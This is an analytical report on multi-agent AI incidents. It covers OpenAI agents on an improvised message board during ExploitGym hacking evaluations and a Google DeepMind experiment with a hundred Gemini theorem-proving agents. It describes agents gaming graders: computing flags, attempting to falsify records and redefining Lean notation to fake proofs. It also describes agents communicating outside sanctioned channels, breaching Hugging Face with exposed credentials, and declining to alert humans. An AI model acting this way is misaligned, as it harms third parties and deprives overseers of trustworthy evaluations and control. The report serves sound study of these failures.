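Self-interest can explain many of the notes. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication often began when an agent left a note or file somewhere as external memory for its own use. Other agents then found it and realised they could use the same place to collaborate. Asking for help is self-interested too. It is harder to explain this way why agents reply to requests or post answers that nobody asked for.

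One possible explanation is that agents contributed to a shared pool because they hoped to get something back. Some agents in July reasoned along these lines. OpenAI writes that agents had "powerful incentives to communicate", since the board let them keep notes, build on others' discoveries and combine the computing power of separate runs. Redwood Research suggests that agents may seek help out of an instinct from subagent training, or as a step towards finishing the task. It considers the idea that they reach out to offer help more speculative.

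The pool probably doesn't explain much of the giving. An agent can read the board without posting, so it benefits equally whether or not it contributes, unless the others withhold answers from agents that don't. It also needs enough time left to use what others post, which SectorAgentFeb16OAI on the German wiki did not expect to have.

A simpler possible explanation is general helpfulness. Developers train models to do what people ask, and a note asking for a file looks much like any other request. Wallace said that agents with different tasks still reasoned that helping the group "could save everyone time as a whole", according to SC Media. Helpfulness explains replies better than unrequested posts, and it doesn't explain why an agent would set aside its own unfinished task.

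On the forum LessWrong, one participant suggested that a family of helpful agents would outcompete a selfish one. But companies typically don't train models by having them compete with other versions, as another participant pointed out about a similar argument. They reward each run for its own answer, so an agent that reads others' answers without sharing its own can score as well as one that helps.

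OpenAI believes the behaviour carried over from multi-agent training, in which models had learned with the collaboration tool that working with other agents is beneficial. The internal research model fits this explanation well, because OpenAI trained it for persistence and multi-agent collaboration, among other things. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the July board, so the habit was not limited to one experimental model.

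How much this explains depends on how OpenAI divides the reward within a team, which it has not disclosed. Some participants in the LessWrong discussion suspect that each agent receives the sum of the team's rewards. Suppose that five agents train this way and only one of them can solve its task alone. Every agent gets a reward of 1 if that agent posts nothing, and 3 if it posts something that lets two others pass. Posting therefore raises the agent's own reward, and a model that has learned this might keep posting in isolated runs, where it earns nothing for doing so. OpenAI used team rewards years ago for agents that played the video game Dota 2, but that is weak evidence of how it trains language models in 2026.

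Ordinary delegation might not have the same effect, because a subagent submits no answer and so has no score to give up. One reply in the discussion is that if a subagent's reward depends on whether the whole task succeeds, it may learn to follow whatever instructions it finds, without weighing anyone's reward. It would then answer a note on a package server for much the same reason that it follows an order from the agent in charge. This is plausible, but it too depends on details of OpenAI's training that are not public.

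*Liquid intelligence*, an essay on the same forum, objects that the effects of team training should show up in newer models, which supposedly had it. It also cites *The AI in the Mirror*, a 2025 study in which models played public goods games. Each player decides how much to pay into a common pot, which then grows and is split among all the players. Models cooperated much more when they knew they were playing against themselves, and the essay reports the same result with GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents on a board full of near-copies might therefore share even without past team rewards. However, the players in the study knew who the others were, while agents on the package server had to guess.

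The LessWrong discussion also covers an Anthropic experiment in which 45 agents were asked to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them received the same prompt and shared a forum. One participant thinks these agents showed less drive to cooperate than OpenAI's, and takes this as a sign that OpenAI's training made the difference. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's agents were allowed to talk and had a common assignment from the start.

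Carry-over still seems the best single explanation for the replies and unrequested answers, because an agent acting from habit doesn't need to expect anything in return. But OpenAI inferred this cause from reading its agents' reasoning after the fact. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, only one with the collaboration tool, and count how often each answers a stranger's note in runs where it should be working alone. OpenAI's report contains no such comparison.

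## The ExploitGym message board: from shared answers to joint work on the scorer, July 2026

OpenAI resumed its evaluations of hacking skills on 7 July, and within a day agents working on a benchmark called ExploitGym were leaving each other messages again. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the messages and the agents' chains of thought, which outsiders never had for the German wiki. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

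The board started out much like the wiki, with agents asking for help and comparing notes. Within two days, most posts were about getting the scorer to pass tasks the agents had not solved. A mistaken belief about the scorer explains much of that change.

### What ExploitGym asks of an agent

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, including OpenAI's Eric Wallace, 2026) contains 898 tasks built from real security flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. An agent receives a program's source code, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. It must use the flaw to run code the program should never allow. As proof, it submits a flag, a secret string stored where only such an attack should be able to reach it.

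To pass, an agent must capture the correct flag by using the specified flaw, not an easier way in. A second AI agent, the judge, checks this by reading the transcript, the record of what the first agent did. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in the original tests, but only 120 passed this check.

Some of the tasks are impossible, because a flaw that crashes a program doesn't necessarily let an attacker control it. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a blog post by an analyst who had studied the benchmark, reports that the benchmark's creators estimated by email that 60 to 70% of the tasks are solvable when the target software's usual defences are off. The post adds that OpenAI may have run the tests with the defences on, in which case the share of impossible tasks would probably be much larger.

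No one has a complete list of the impossible tasks. The models that Wang and colleagues tested together solved 239 tasks, about 27%, which means that many of the unsolved tasks must be hard but possible. An agent that has failed for hours may not be able to tell whether its task is possible.

An agent that fails at a task may give up instead of cheating. In the original tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often decided that a flaw was unusable and stopped early. By contrast, most of the agents on the July board ran OpenAI's internal research model, which the company had trained to be persistent, and some had budgets that let them run for days.

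### A request for help

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, each meant to work alone. One agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, worked out that the flaw in its task could not reveal the flag, because the program discarded the faulty code's output before anything else could use it.

The agent had also noticed that others were fetching software from the same package server, and reasoned that they "may solve same or related tasks". Late on 8 July it left a message there saying it was stuck and looking for an idea.

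Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, the totals were 76 agents and 1,953 messages. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, although most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board.

PHASEONE10841 did not realise that it had prompted the other agents to post, and concluded that many of them had discovered messaging at the same moment. It was partly right, because a smaller board had been running elsewhere on the server for about five hours without its knowledge. Agents started the two boards independently on the same day, which supports OpenAI's view that the habit came from training, though sharing a server may also have contributed.

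### Teams with the same task

Agents discussed ways to cheat the scorer from the start, but in the first few hours most of the messages were about real solutions to their tasks. OpenAI had not permitted this kind of teamwork either, since it intended each agent to work alone.

The exchanges were more conversational than those on the wiki. One agent, V8REG, asked another, V8BIGINT392B, how it had triggered a browser flaw. V8REG thought its own task was impossible and wanted to know if the method could be adapted. Another agent asked LIBRAW42535 for a working attack it claimed to have. LIBRAW42535 replied that its attack was for a different flaw, but offered to review the other agent's work if that agent sent the exact version of the code. Over the whole period, Wijk and colleagues count about 19,000 questions and requests, and about 37,000 messages that gave information, ideas or replies.

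Many agents could help each other directly because they were working on the same task. If OpenAI used the whole benchmark, the tens of thousands of agents would average more than twenty per task. Agents that found their "exact duplicates" formed teams with them. Three agents on task 23619, for instance, signed themselves 23619B, 23619E and 23619F. 23619E found the board's main list too crowded, so it set up an inbox where the other two could leave messages. Within hours, other agents were copying the idea.

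Shared answers were obviously useful to teams like this. They were much less useful to an agent with a different task, since a partial attack on a browser doesn't help an agent stuck on a Linux task.

### Notes for a successor

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger remaining budget. It also took a name beginning with PHASEONE (OpenAI has redacted the rest). It asked PHASEONE10841 for full notes and promised to give credit.

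PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer could "take over research", compressed its notes into a file and posted them in pieces. The newcomer thanked it and dropped at least one line of inquiry because the notes showed that PHASEONE10841 had already pursued it.

This arrangement was efficient, but it made the budgets unreliable for comparison. A developer may give some runs a small budget and others a large one to see how much the extra time helps. Here, the run with the large budget started with the findings of the run with the small one, so any success would have been due partly to each. Other agents also tried to pass on what they knew as their runs were ending.

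The successor also inherited its predecessor's mistakes. PHASEONE10841 told it that the board already had a way to work out the flags but could not use that method because the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL".

### An answer to every task

Within an hour of the board's first message, an agent called c03220 had suggested the idea behind that method, which was that ExploitGym computes each flag from details of the task, using a formula that agents could reconstruct from public information. Another agent, V8SAME, later extracted the real flag from its target and confirmed that it matched the formula's result. In a shorter post with the same title as the full investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says agents had this universal cheat within four hours.

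An ordinary shared answer helps only agents with the same task, but the formula gave every agent the flag for its own task. A flag is supposed to prove that an attack worked, and the formula produced flags without any attack, so it was more like an exploit than like the figures posted on the wiki.

The agents could apparently have stopped at this point. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not switched on the judge that reads transcripts, so an agent that submitted its computed flag would have passed.

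It is not known how many eventually did. The investigators did not look closely at what agents submitted when their budgets ran out, and some transcripts were missing their endings. At least one agent, 49903, seems to have settled for its computed flag at the end.

### Why the agents held back

The agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes the judge, and their instructions said that only the specified flaw would count. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* quotes the original tests' wording, that the attack "must rely on the given vulnerability", though OpenAI may have changed it. The agents concluded that a model would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag another way. They called this kind of scorer "causal". Their conclusion was sensible and would have been correct if OpenAI had run the benchmark as its creators designed it.

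Because of this belief, agents on this board thought that coming across an answer would probably ruin their chance to pass, whereas on the German wiki it had saved agents time. They expected the judge to look for the first place in a transcript where the flag appeared. If an agent had already seen its computed flag, they thought even a genuine attack later on might not be enough to pass. They called such an agent "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flags for their tasks.

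They also had no easy way to find out that they were wrong. An agent could have submitted a computed flag to test the belief, but an agent's run ends when it submits, so it would not have learned its score or been able to tell the others.

The prospect of a judge seems to have kept many agents from submitting the flag straight away. They looked for a way to satisfy the judge as well, rather than return to honest work, which many considered hopeless because their tasks were impossible.

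### Joint work on the scorer

This gave agents with different tasks a common project. Each could compute a correct flag but now needed to make it look as if the flag came from exploiting the specified flaw. Poisoned agents also needed to hide that they had already seen the flag. An agent that solved either problem would have solved it for the others too.

By 10 July most of the messages were about the scorer. Agents tried to replace their targets with easier ones, falsify the records of what they had done, and interfere with the grading. By 13 July they had found no general way to get a pass. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, an agent falsified part of its record in a small test, but Wijk and colleagues found no case where an agent used this to pass a task.

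PHASEONE10841's successor became one of the main organisers. It thought there were "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that could be traced to it.

The agents also made rules for working together. Some files had an owner, and agents could post HOLD or VETO to stop a plan. In one case, a file a team needed disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was supposed to write there. It looked up how others had handled a similar case, announced a countdown and restored the file when no one objected. The owner later thanked the teammate. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, heard nothing and went ahead.

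Wijk and colleagues think the board reached several milestones that no single agent could have reached, even with much more time. They are less sure how much the coordination helped overall and how much it distracted the agents. The agents' messages spread mistakes as well as discoveries. One agent predicted from two earlier events when many of the agents' containers would next restart, and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but the restart did not happen. More seriously, the organisers never corrected their mistaken view of the scorer, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive a judge that OpenAI was not using.

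The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents were looking for records of earlier ExploitGym runs there, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online and posted them to the board. The next day it found a way into the company's systems, and hundreds of agents left their other projects to join in. About 700 took part, including over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board. OpenAI reports that they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

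The attack weakened early on 12 July, when many runs ended at the same time. The investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then the agents had learned little that would help them with the scorer.

### How the investigators studied the agents' reasoning

The evidence about motives comes from about 1,300 transcripts, and how OpenAI chose them affects what they can show. OpenAI first supplied about 285, found by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. It then searched for every ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the main board and supplied 1,196, some of which were already in the first set. Wijk and colleagues checked the combined set by picking 100 messages at random, and could trace 99 of them to agents whose transcripts they had.

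The set is therefore nearly complete for agents that used the board, but it contains hardly any other agents. Some agents with impossible tasks may have given up or kept trying alone. Without their transcripts, there is no way to tell how likely an agent with an impossible task is to look for others.

Many transcripts are millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes), too much for three people to read in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. Agents running the same model had taken part in the attack, which made it an awkward choice, but the investigators say they could not have covered so much material without AI help.

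The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one transcript, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second GPT-5.6 Sol agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved it. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

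OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators could not run the internal research model because OpenAI had deactivated it. They could study the reasons agents gave in their chains of thought, but could not test where those reasons came from.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, and it limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to thirty. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but they admit that they made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents.

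### The reasons agents gave for joining

To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, about 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or transcripts of past attempts | 89 |
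| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting its target program | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour | 21 |

When limited to one main reason per agent, the model listed the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30. These two reasons are hard to separate because an agent might use an old transcript to copy the solution or to see what the scorer had accepted.

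The agents had almost four reasons each on average, which may reflect their uncertainty more than the strength of their motives. They often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help. JAN183411, which became one of the main coordinators of the attack, reasoned that old logs might contain "novel exploration" even if all the earlier attempts had failed. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully, so small differences between the rows mean little.

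Only 21 agents mentioned helping others, but the labels cover only the decision to join the attack. Elsewhere, agents often posted discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. One reasoned that keeping a flaw to itself might be unfair, because many other agents had tasks and deadlines too. It also noted that nothing in its task told the agents to help each other, and that the board was risky for that reason.

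The investigators noticed no agents free-riding, that is, working only on their own tasks while encouraging others to do the work that everyone needed. Agents preferred projects that might also help them, and a few stuck to their own tasks, but most joined whatever the group was doing without calculating what they would get out of it. Agents rarely made explicit offers to help in return for help.

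This counts against the idea that agents contributed mainly to get something back, but the evidence is incomplete because the investigators didn't search specifically for free-riders. They ran twelve systematic searches through the transcripts, including one for agents that helped others.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

The clearest examples of helping were experiments that could make an agent fail its own task. Some agents tried to crash their own target programs to see what would replace those programs. Others arranged for the board to receive information about the scorer after they had submitted and their runs had ended. An agent preparing one of these reports reasoned that it would never see the result, but that setting it up would be altruistic.

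The successor put certain agents in charge of recruiting volunteers, and they approached agents with little to lose because they were poisoned or had almost used up their budgets. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it would lose nothing because it was already poisoned, while the result would save "hundreds". The same agent also appears to have told KAM1196A to submit a wrong flag on purpose instead of the computed one. KAM1196A weighed its reluctance to throw away its remaining budget against fairness to the others and decided to keep its promise, though the investigators could not confirm that it followed through.

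One volunteer still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it. After others urged it to go ahead, it concluded that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that giving them up was rational.

That conclusion depended on the mistaken belief about the scorer. If OpenAI was not using the judge, a poisoned agent already had a flag that would pass, and the volunteers were unknowingly giving up a success.

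Agents were sometimes more careful when they thought they still had a chance. Agent 49903 had invented the method for getting reports about the scorer, and several others had tried it. As its deadline approached, 49903 estimated that a more ambitious version of the method had perhaps a 20% chance of ruining its submission and less than a 5% chance of being useful. It deleted the experiment minutes before submitting.

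These cases fit more than one explanation of why agents help each other. An agent that calls its act altruistic sounds generally helpful. Another volunteer reasoned "We should obey collective", which sounds more like a subagent following orders. The reasons an agent writes in its chain of thought may also not be the real cause of its actions.

### Hesitation without much effect

The agents knew that they were going beyond their tasks. The investigators searched a sample of only 10 to 30 transcripts for evidence of this, and found that agents often wrote that an action was unintended. The investigators found no transcript in which an agent decided that attacking Hugging Face was part of the test. One agent observed that the user had authorised only the target server.

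A few agents changed course. One recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another had credentials that could delete or restart Hugging Face machines and chose not to do either because of the ethical risk, but it kept using its stolen access for other things. Most carried on after noting the problem. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

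The agents could also restrain one another. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset, from an account it had no right to use, to ask for access. It was unsure whether this was acceptable, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access, and the first dropped the plan. The agent that objected was apparently 38148c, which had found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and then the way into the company's systems.

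Agents rarely considered telling a human. A search of all the transcripts for agents that thought about reporting the cheating or the attack returned ten results, of which only three to six were real. None of these agents alerted a human. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another recognised "a massive real HF security breach" but noted that there was no user to notify, and it did not look for another way to report it. An agent that saw a private key in some logs called for urgent containment, but it posted the call on the message board.

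## One hundred theorem provers and a shared library: the Google DeepMind experiment

OpenAI's agents had to find their own ways to reach one another, but in an experiment at Google DeepMind, researchers built the channels and told the agents to cooperate. The agents were expected to read one another's work, yet cheating still spread through the group in less than half an hour.

Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind posted *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* on 3 September 2026. It has not been peer reviewed. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the team wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates and had not planned to test for cheating.

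### How the experiment worked

The technology site tbreak reports that all hundred agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the same core instructions. Each had its own isolated environment for running code and a randomly chosen persona, such as a mathematician specialising in number theory or combinatorics. The agents were instructed to act as researchers at a conference.

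The agents had to prove 71 statements from Formal Conjectures, a collection of problems written in Lean 4. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step of a proof. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the file, which normally makes cheating difficult.

Some of the problems were easy exercises, and others were classical theorems or recent research results. The hardest were open conjectures. One concerned whether the square of a prime ever divides a Fermat number, which is a number such as 17 or 257 that is one more than 2 raised to a power of two. Problems like this were close to impossible in practice.

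The bulletin board, private messages and shared library were meant to help the agents collaborate. An agent could learn a technique from an accepted proof in the library and use it on another problem, much as mathematicians learn from published proofs. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* contrasts these approved channels with those OpenAI's agents improvised. The agents also had a feedback tool for reporting bugs and grievances to the organisers.

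The system prompt, the standing instructions given to every agent, required "mathematically genuine" proofs and said cheaters would get zero credit, but only the grader enforced this.

Another rule made the agents compete, against the spirit of a conference. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) explains that each problem locked permanently once the grader accepted a submission for it. Only the agent that made that submission received credit, so an agent that had almost finished a proof could lose the problem to a faster one.

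### Making a hard statement trivial

The run began at 11:18 UTC. By 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, and 34 remained.

The grader searched each file for forbidden keywords, compared the parts agents were not allowed to change with the original text, and confirmed that the file compiled in Lean without errors. It also had to extract the answer from the text of the submission.

An agent called prover-theta ran into a bug in how the grader extracted answers. The grader used a text pattern that stopped too early when an answer contained nested brackets, so ((2 + 3) × 4), for example, might lose everything after the 3. prover-theta got round this by giving its answer a name elsewhere in the file and submitting the name. An honest agent might have needed the same workaround, so this wasn't necessarily cheating, although tbreak reports that prover-theta recorded it as an "elegant_answer_hack".

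The agent then noticed that the grader's list of forbidden keywords covered only four Lean commands. The list left out local notation, which lets an author define what a symbol means within a file. It exists to make long expressions readable, but an agent could also use it to change the meaning of the statement it had to prove.

Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, can serve as a toy example. It states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose an agent adds a line to its part of the file that makes "prime" mean "whole number". The conjecture still reads the same, but it now means that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two whole numbers, which the agent can prove by writing n = 0 + n.

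The agent could change the condition instead. If it redefines "greater than" so that no number is greater than 2, the statement no longer applies to any number, and Lean accepts it because it has no counterexamples. The agents in the experiment used both approaches, making either the conclusion always true or an assumption always false.

A file like this passes every check. The wording of the conjecture is unchanged and none of the forbidden keywords appears. Lean correctly compiles the file because the altered statement is true and its proof is valid. The grader checked that the agent had proved something and that the wording was right, but not that the words still had their usual meaning.

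By 12:43 the agents had credit for all 34 remaining problems. Le Fil IA's *Des agents IA dénoncent leurs collègues tricheurs* (2026), an automated French summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the problems included the Jacobian conjecture, a notoriously hard problem about polynomials, and that many of the fake proofs were a single line of code.

Before the discovery, the group solved a problem every 92 seconds on average. Afterwards, it got credit for one every 48 seconds. That pace alone would not have looked absurd to someone watching only the number of solved problems, but the rate roughly doubled when the difficulty of the remaining problems should have slowed it drastically.

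### How other agents learned the trick

prover-theta didn't have to tell anyone what it had found. The system published its accepted files automatically, and agents looking through the library for good techniques came across them. They worked out how the fakes passed, wrote the method into their own reference files and applied it to other problems.

A genuine proof is most useful to agents working on similar mathematics, but cheating by redefining the symbols takes almost no mathematics, so agents could reuse one example on problems in any field. The library was supposed to help agents build on each other's successes, but it included whatever the grader accepted, so one error in the grader added a method of cheating to the reference material.

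Agents also deliberately shared the trick in private messages. This is odd in a race, because each rival that learns the method leaves fewer problems for the sender to solve. But the agents had been told to collaborate, and some may have been following that instruction. That would be a more ordinary explanation than the ones for the German wiki, where agents helped each other without being told to.

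The method could also have remained available after the run ended. The Next Web reports that prover-theta saved it in its own memory as a breakthrough to keep for future runs.

### Who cheated and who didn't

Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups. There were a hundred agents, so the reported percentages are also numbers of agents. The last column below leaves out the agents that never noticed the trick.

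| Group | What the agents did | Agents out of 100 | Share of the 38 that noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | Used the trick, disregarding the rules | 9 | 24% |
| Converts | Held back at first, then used it | 5 | 13% |
| Whistleblowers | Refused and objected | 24 | 63% |
| Unaware | Kept working on real proofs | 62 | – |

Of the 38 agents that noticed the trick, 14 used it, or about 37%. The usual headline figure is 14% because it counts all the agents, most of which never noticed the trick and so never had to decide whether to use it. Whistleblowers also make up a larger share when only the agents that knew are counted, and were a clear majority of them. The word "viral", which Clark quotes from the paper, seems a little strong, since most of the group knew nothing about the trick while others used it on all the remaining problems.

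The researchers grouped the agents by what they did, but some agents fit more than one group. Two that cheated, prover-zeta and prover-iota, also reported the flaw and suggested how to repair it. There is also no separate group for agents that noticed the trick, declined to use it and said nothing. Any such agent must have been counted among the whistleblowers or the unaware. Clark, The Next Web and Kumari all describe the groups without explaining how the researchers decided borderline cases, so differences of a few agents in the group counts should not carry much weight.

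The agents split even though they were all the same model. One explanation for the German wiki, from noze, is that copies of a model tend to respond to the same problem in the same way. Here they responded differently, perhaps because their problems weren't quite the same. An agent that had just lost a theorem to a fake proof was in a different position from one that found the fake while looking for a technique. The personas and the randomness in how a model generates text may also have mattered.

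tbreak writes that the agents again divided into cheaters, converts and whistleblowers in independent runs, and The Next Web also says the behaviour reproduced. Neither gives the number of runs or the size of the groups in each, so their reports don't show how stable these proportions are. The published timeline and counts come from a single run, which tbreak calls the first documented one.

The figure of 24 out of 100 is less certain here than it would be in an opinion poll, where the usual margin of error would be about 8 points either way, because the agents read each other's files and reacted to each other's messages. If prover-theta had found the flaw half an hour earlier, or a whistleblower had found it first, the sizes of the groups might have been very different. The reported repeats are good evidence that the outcome wasn't a fluke, but they don't establish that about a quarter of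 Gemini agents will object to cheating.

### Why the converts changed their minds

The five converts are the most informative group because they had a reason not to cheat and later abandoned it. Their notes suggest two causes for the change.

One was that nobody seemed to be punishing the cheats. At first, prover-mu took the threat of zero credit seriously. It then saw other agents' fake proofs pass and enter the library, and concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". This was a reasonable inference, and correct within the run. In the library, agents could see both how to fake a proof and that fake proofs passed. OpenAI's agents on ExploitGym had no such evidence, and many held back from submitting answers because of a judge that was apparently switched off.

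According to Kumari, the agents came to treat the automated checks, rather than their instructions, as the real rules. This is a familiar risk when a prompt threatens a consequence that the system doesn't carry out. Agents that can see what the grader accepts can learn whether the threat is real without breaking any rule themselves.

The other cause was the lock on solved problems. The agent prover-nu tried to beat the cheaters "with math alone" and started cheating only after losing problems to them. Another, prover-zeta, recorded an "ethical dilemma", then cheated faster as the supply of problems shrank. It probably also wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!"

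Honest work looked pointless because the grader closed a problem once it accepted a fake proof, so an agent could not earn credit for a better proof later. An agent that started a genuine proof at 12:15 had 27 minutes to finish if it happened to choose the last problem to be closed, and less time otherwise. If the fakes arrived at a steady rate, half the remaining problems were closed after about 14 minutes.

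The lock therefore penalized honest agents in a way that the faulty grader alone did not. If every valid proof had earned credit, whenever it arrived, prover-nu would have lost nothing when another agent cheated, though it might still have minded the cheat getting the same credit for far less work. But prover-mu's reason would still have applied, because the threat would have been just as empty.

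The agents' notes may not fully explain their behavior, but the notes fit the sequence of events well, and both pressures were really present in the experiment.

### What the whistleblowers did

prover-beta started investigating after it lost a difficult problem. It found the redefined symbols in the library and messaged three other agents: "I am appalled to inform you that we have been swindled!" It also filed formal bug reports asking the organisers to disqualify the cheaters. Then it wrote in its research journal that it would stop proving theorems until someone restored the integrity of the system.

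prover-rho went about it more like a security researcher. It built a test file of its own, confirmed that the trick worked and did not submit the result. It announced the problem on the public board, calling the conference "a sham", and filed a bug report that named the method. After saving the flaw in its memory, it quit.

Other agents told their peers not to cheat, or demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems. According to Le Fil IA, some publicly threatened to disqualify cheaters, though they had no power to do so.

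Several agents sent useful technical advice. They proposed examining the structure of the code for redefined symbols, because adding to the list of forbidden keywords would leave the next loophole open. They also suggested comparing the statement an agent had proved with the intended one, in a separate environment that the agent couldn't alter.

None of this stopped the cheating. The researchers did not read the feedback tool's reports until after the run. The agents could warn each other, but they could not remove a fake from the library, dispute another agent's claim or reopen a problem.

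The warning also came too late. prover-rho posted that all the problems had already been solved with notation tricks, so there were none left to protect. An earlier post might have helped, but naming the method would also have informed potential cheaters. An agent that boycotted the task or quit left the remaining problems to those still willing to take them.

The researchers are encouraged that so many agents objected without instructions to do so. However, the prompt had told the agents that cheating was forbidden, so they did not have to come up with that rule themselves. They also had a tool for complaining. In the transcripts of the July attack on Hugging Face, investigators found no agent that alerted a human, but those agents had no similar tool.

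Rivalry may also explain some of the objections. An agent that lost a problem to a fake proof was cheated out of credit, and prover-beta began its investigation after such a loss. If rivalry did play a part, the rule that pushed some agents to cheat also gave others a reason to object. On ExploitGym, one agent's pass took nothing away from another, so agents there had less reason to complain about each other.

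prover-phi suspected that the organisers were testing it. It guessed that they had planted the open problems "to test for exploitation and alignment". The Next Web calls this guess correct, which is hard to square with the same article's statement that nobody set out to test for cheating. An agent that thinks it is under observation may behave better than it otherwise would. There is no published count of how many whistleblowers shared this suspicion, so it is unclear how far it affected the 24%.

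### Was it only a faulty grader?

Every fake proof passed because of gaps in a fairly basic grader, so one could dismiss the episode as a software bug. A grader that compared the meaning of each statement with the original would have rejected any proof that depended on redefined symbols. Lean is unusually well suited to this check because it replaces notation with the underlying definitions when it processes a file, so a program can compare the two statements whatever symbols the agent chose.

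Paglieri and colleagues reject this reading. They argue that after each repair to a grader, agents quickly and persistently look for new flaws. This argument is weak for the trick in their experiment, because the comparison just described would block a whole class of redefinitions at once. It is more convincing for tasks such as writing software, where the designer usually has no complete formal definition of a good solution. Even in Lean, a person has to translate the conjecture into code. If a mistake in that translation makes the statement easy, an agent can prove it validly without altering it.

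The stronger part of their reply is about how the experiment was organised. They call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity", meaning that the agents could recognise cheating but had no means to stop it. TecnoAndroid's *Google DeepMind, 100 agenti AI e un exploit diffuso in 27 minuti* likewise reports that the paper attributes the outcome to poor design and weak supervision, not a malicious instinct. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since a grader is part of the design, but they differ over how much the rest of the design mattered.

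Without the library or private messages, prover-theta would still have had its trick and could have claimed one problem after another. In the real run, at most 14 agents spent 27 minutes on the fakes, for a total of 378 minutes of work. One agent would have needed a little over six hours to do the same work, and probably much less, because the real cheaters spent some of their time learning the trick and competing for the same problems.

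One agent that could fool the grader was enough to make the group's score worthless, even without communication, because all the agents drew on one set of problems. Communication made the collapse faster and raised the number of cheats from one to as many as 14. An organiser who checked the feedback tool once an hour could have caught a lone cheat partway through, but would probably have missed the actual episode entirely because it was so fast.

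If the hundred agents had worked in isolation, each on its own copy of the 71 problems, the honest agents would have kept their scores and still had reason to continue, whatever prover-theta did. But the developer would have lost any benefit of the agents working together. The size of that benefit is unknown, because some of the 37 genuine solutions were to easy problems that many agents could presumably have solved alone.

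The 34 solutions counted because the grader was faulty. The library and messages explain most of the speed, and the lock explains at least some of the conversions. These explanations are based on the timeline and the agents' notes. Testing them more firmly would require runs that change one feature at a time, such as removing the lock but keeping the faulty grader. The reports of repeat runs mention no such comparison.

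The paper also defends open communication because the whistleblowers needed it as much as the cheaters did. Prover-beta could not have inspected the fakes without the library, but its audit changed nothing during the run, and the researchers could have seen without a whistleblower that something was wrong with a one-line proof of the Jacobian conjecture. Reports like prover-rho's would be far more useful on routine work, where a false success looks like a real one.

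The paper also warns that depriving agents of legitimate communication channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels", as quoted in the Indian Express. To prevent this, it proposes monitored channels, along with rules and sanctions that the agents themselves can apply. Its evidence for the warning comes from the OpenAI incidents it cites. The DeepMind experiment can't show what agents would do without permission to talk, because all hundred had it from the start.

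## Copying what earlier runs and other people left behind

The DeepMind agents learned their trick from a library the researchers had built for them. Agents have also found finished work in places not set up for sharing, such as the later history of a software project, a walkthrough of a hacking puzzle, or an online account left open after another test run.

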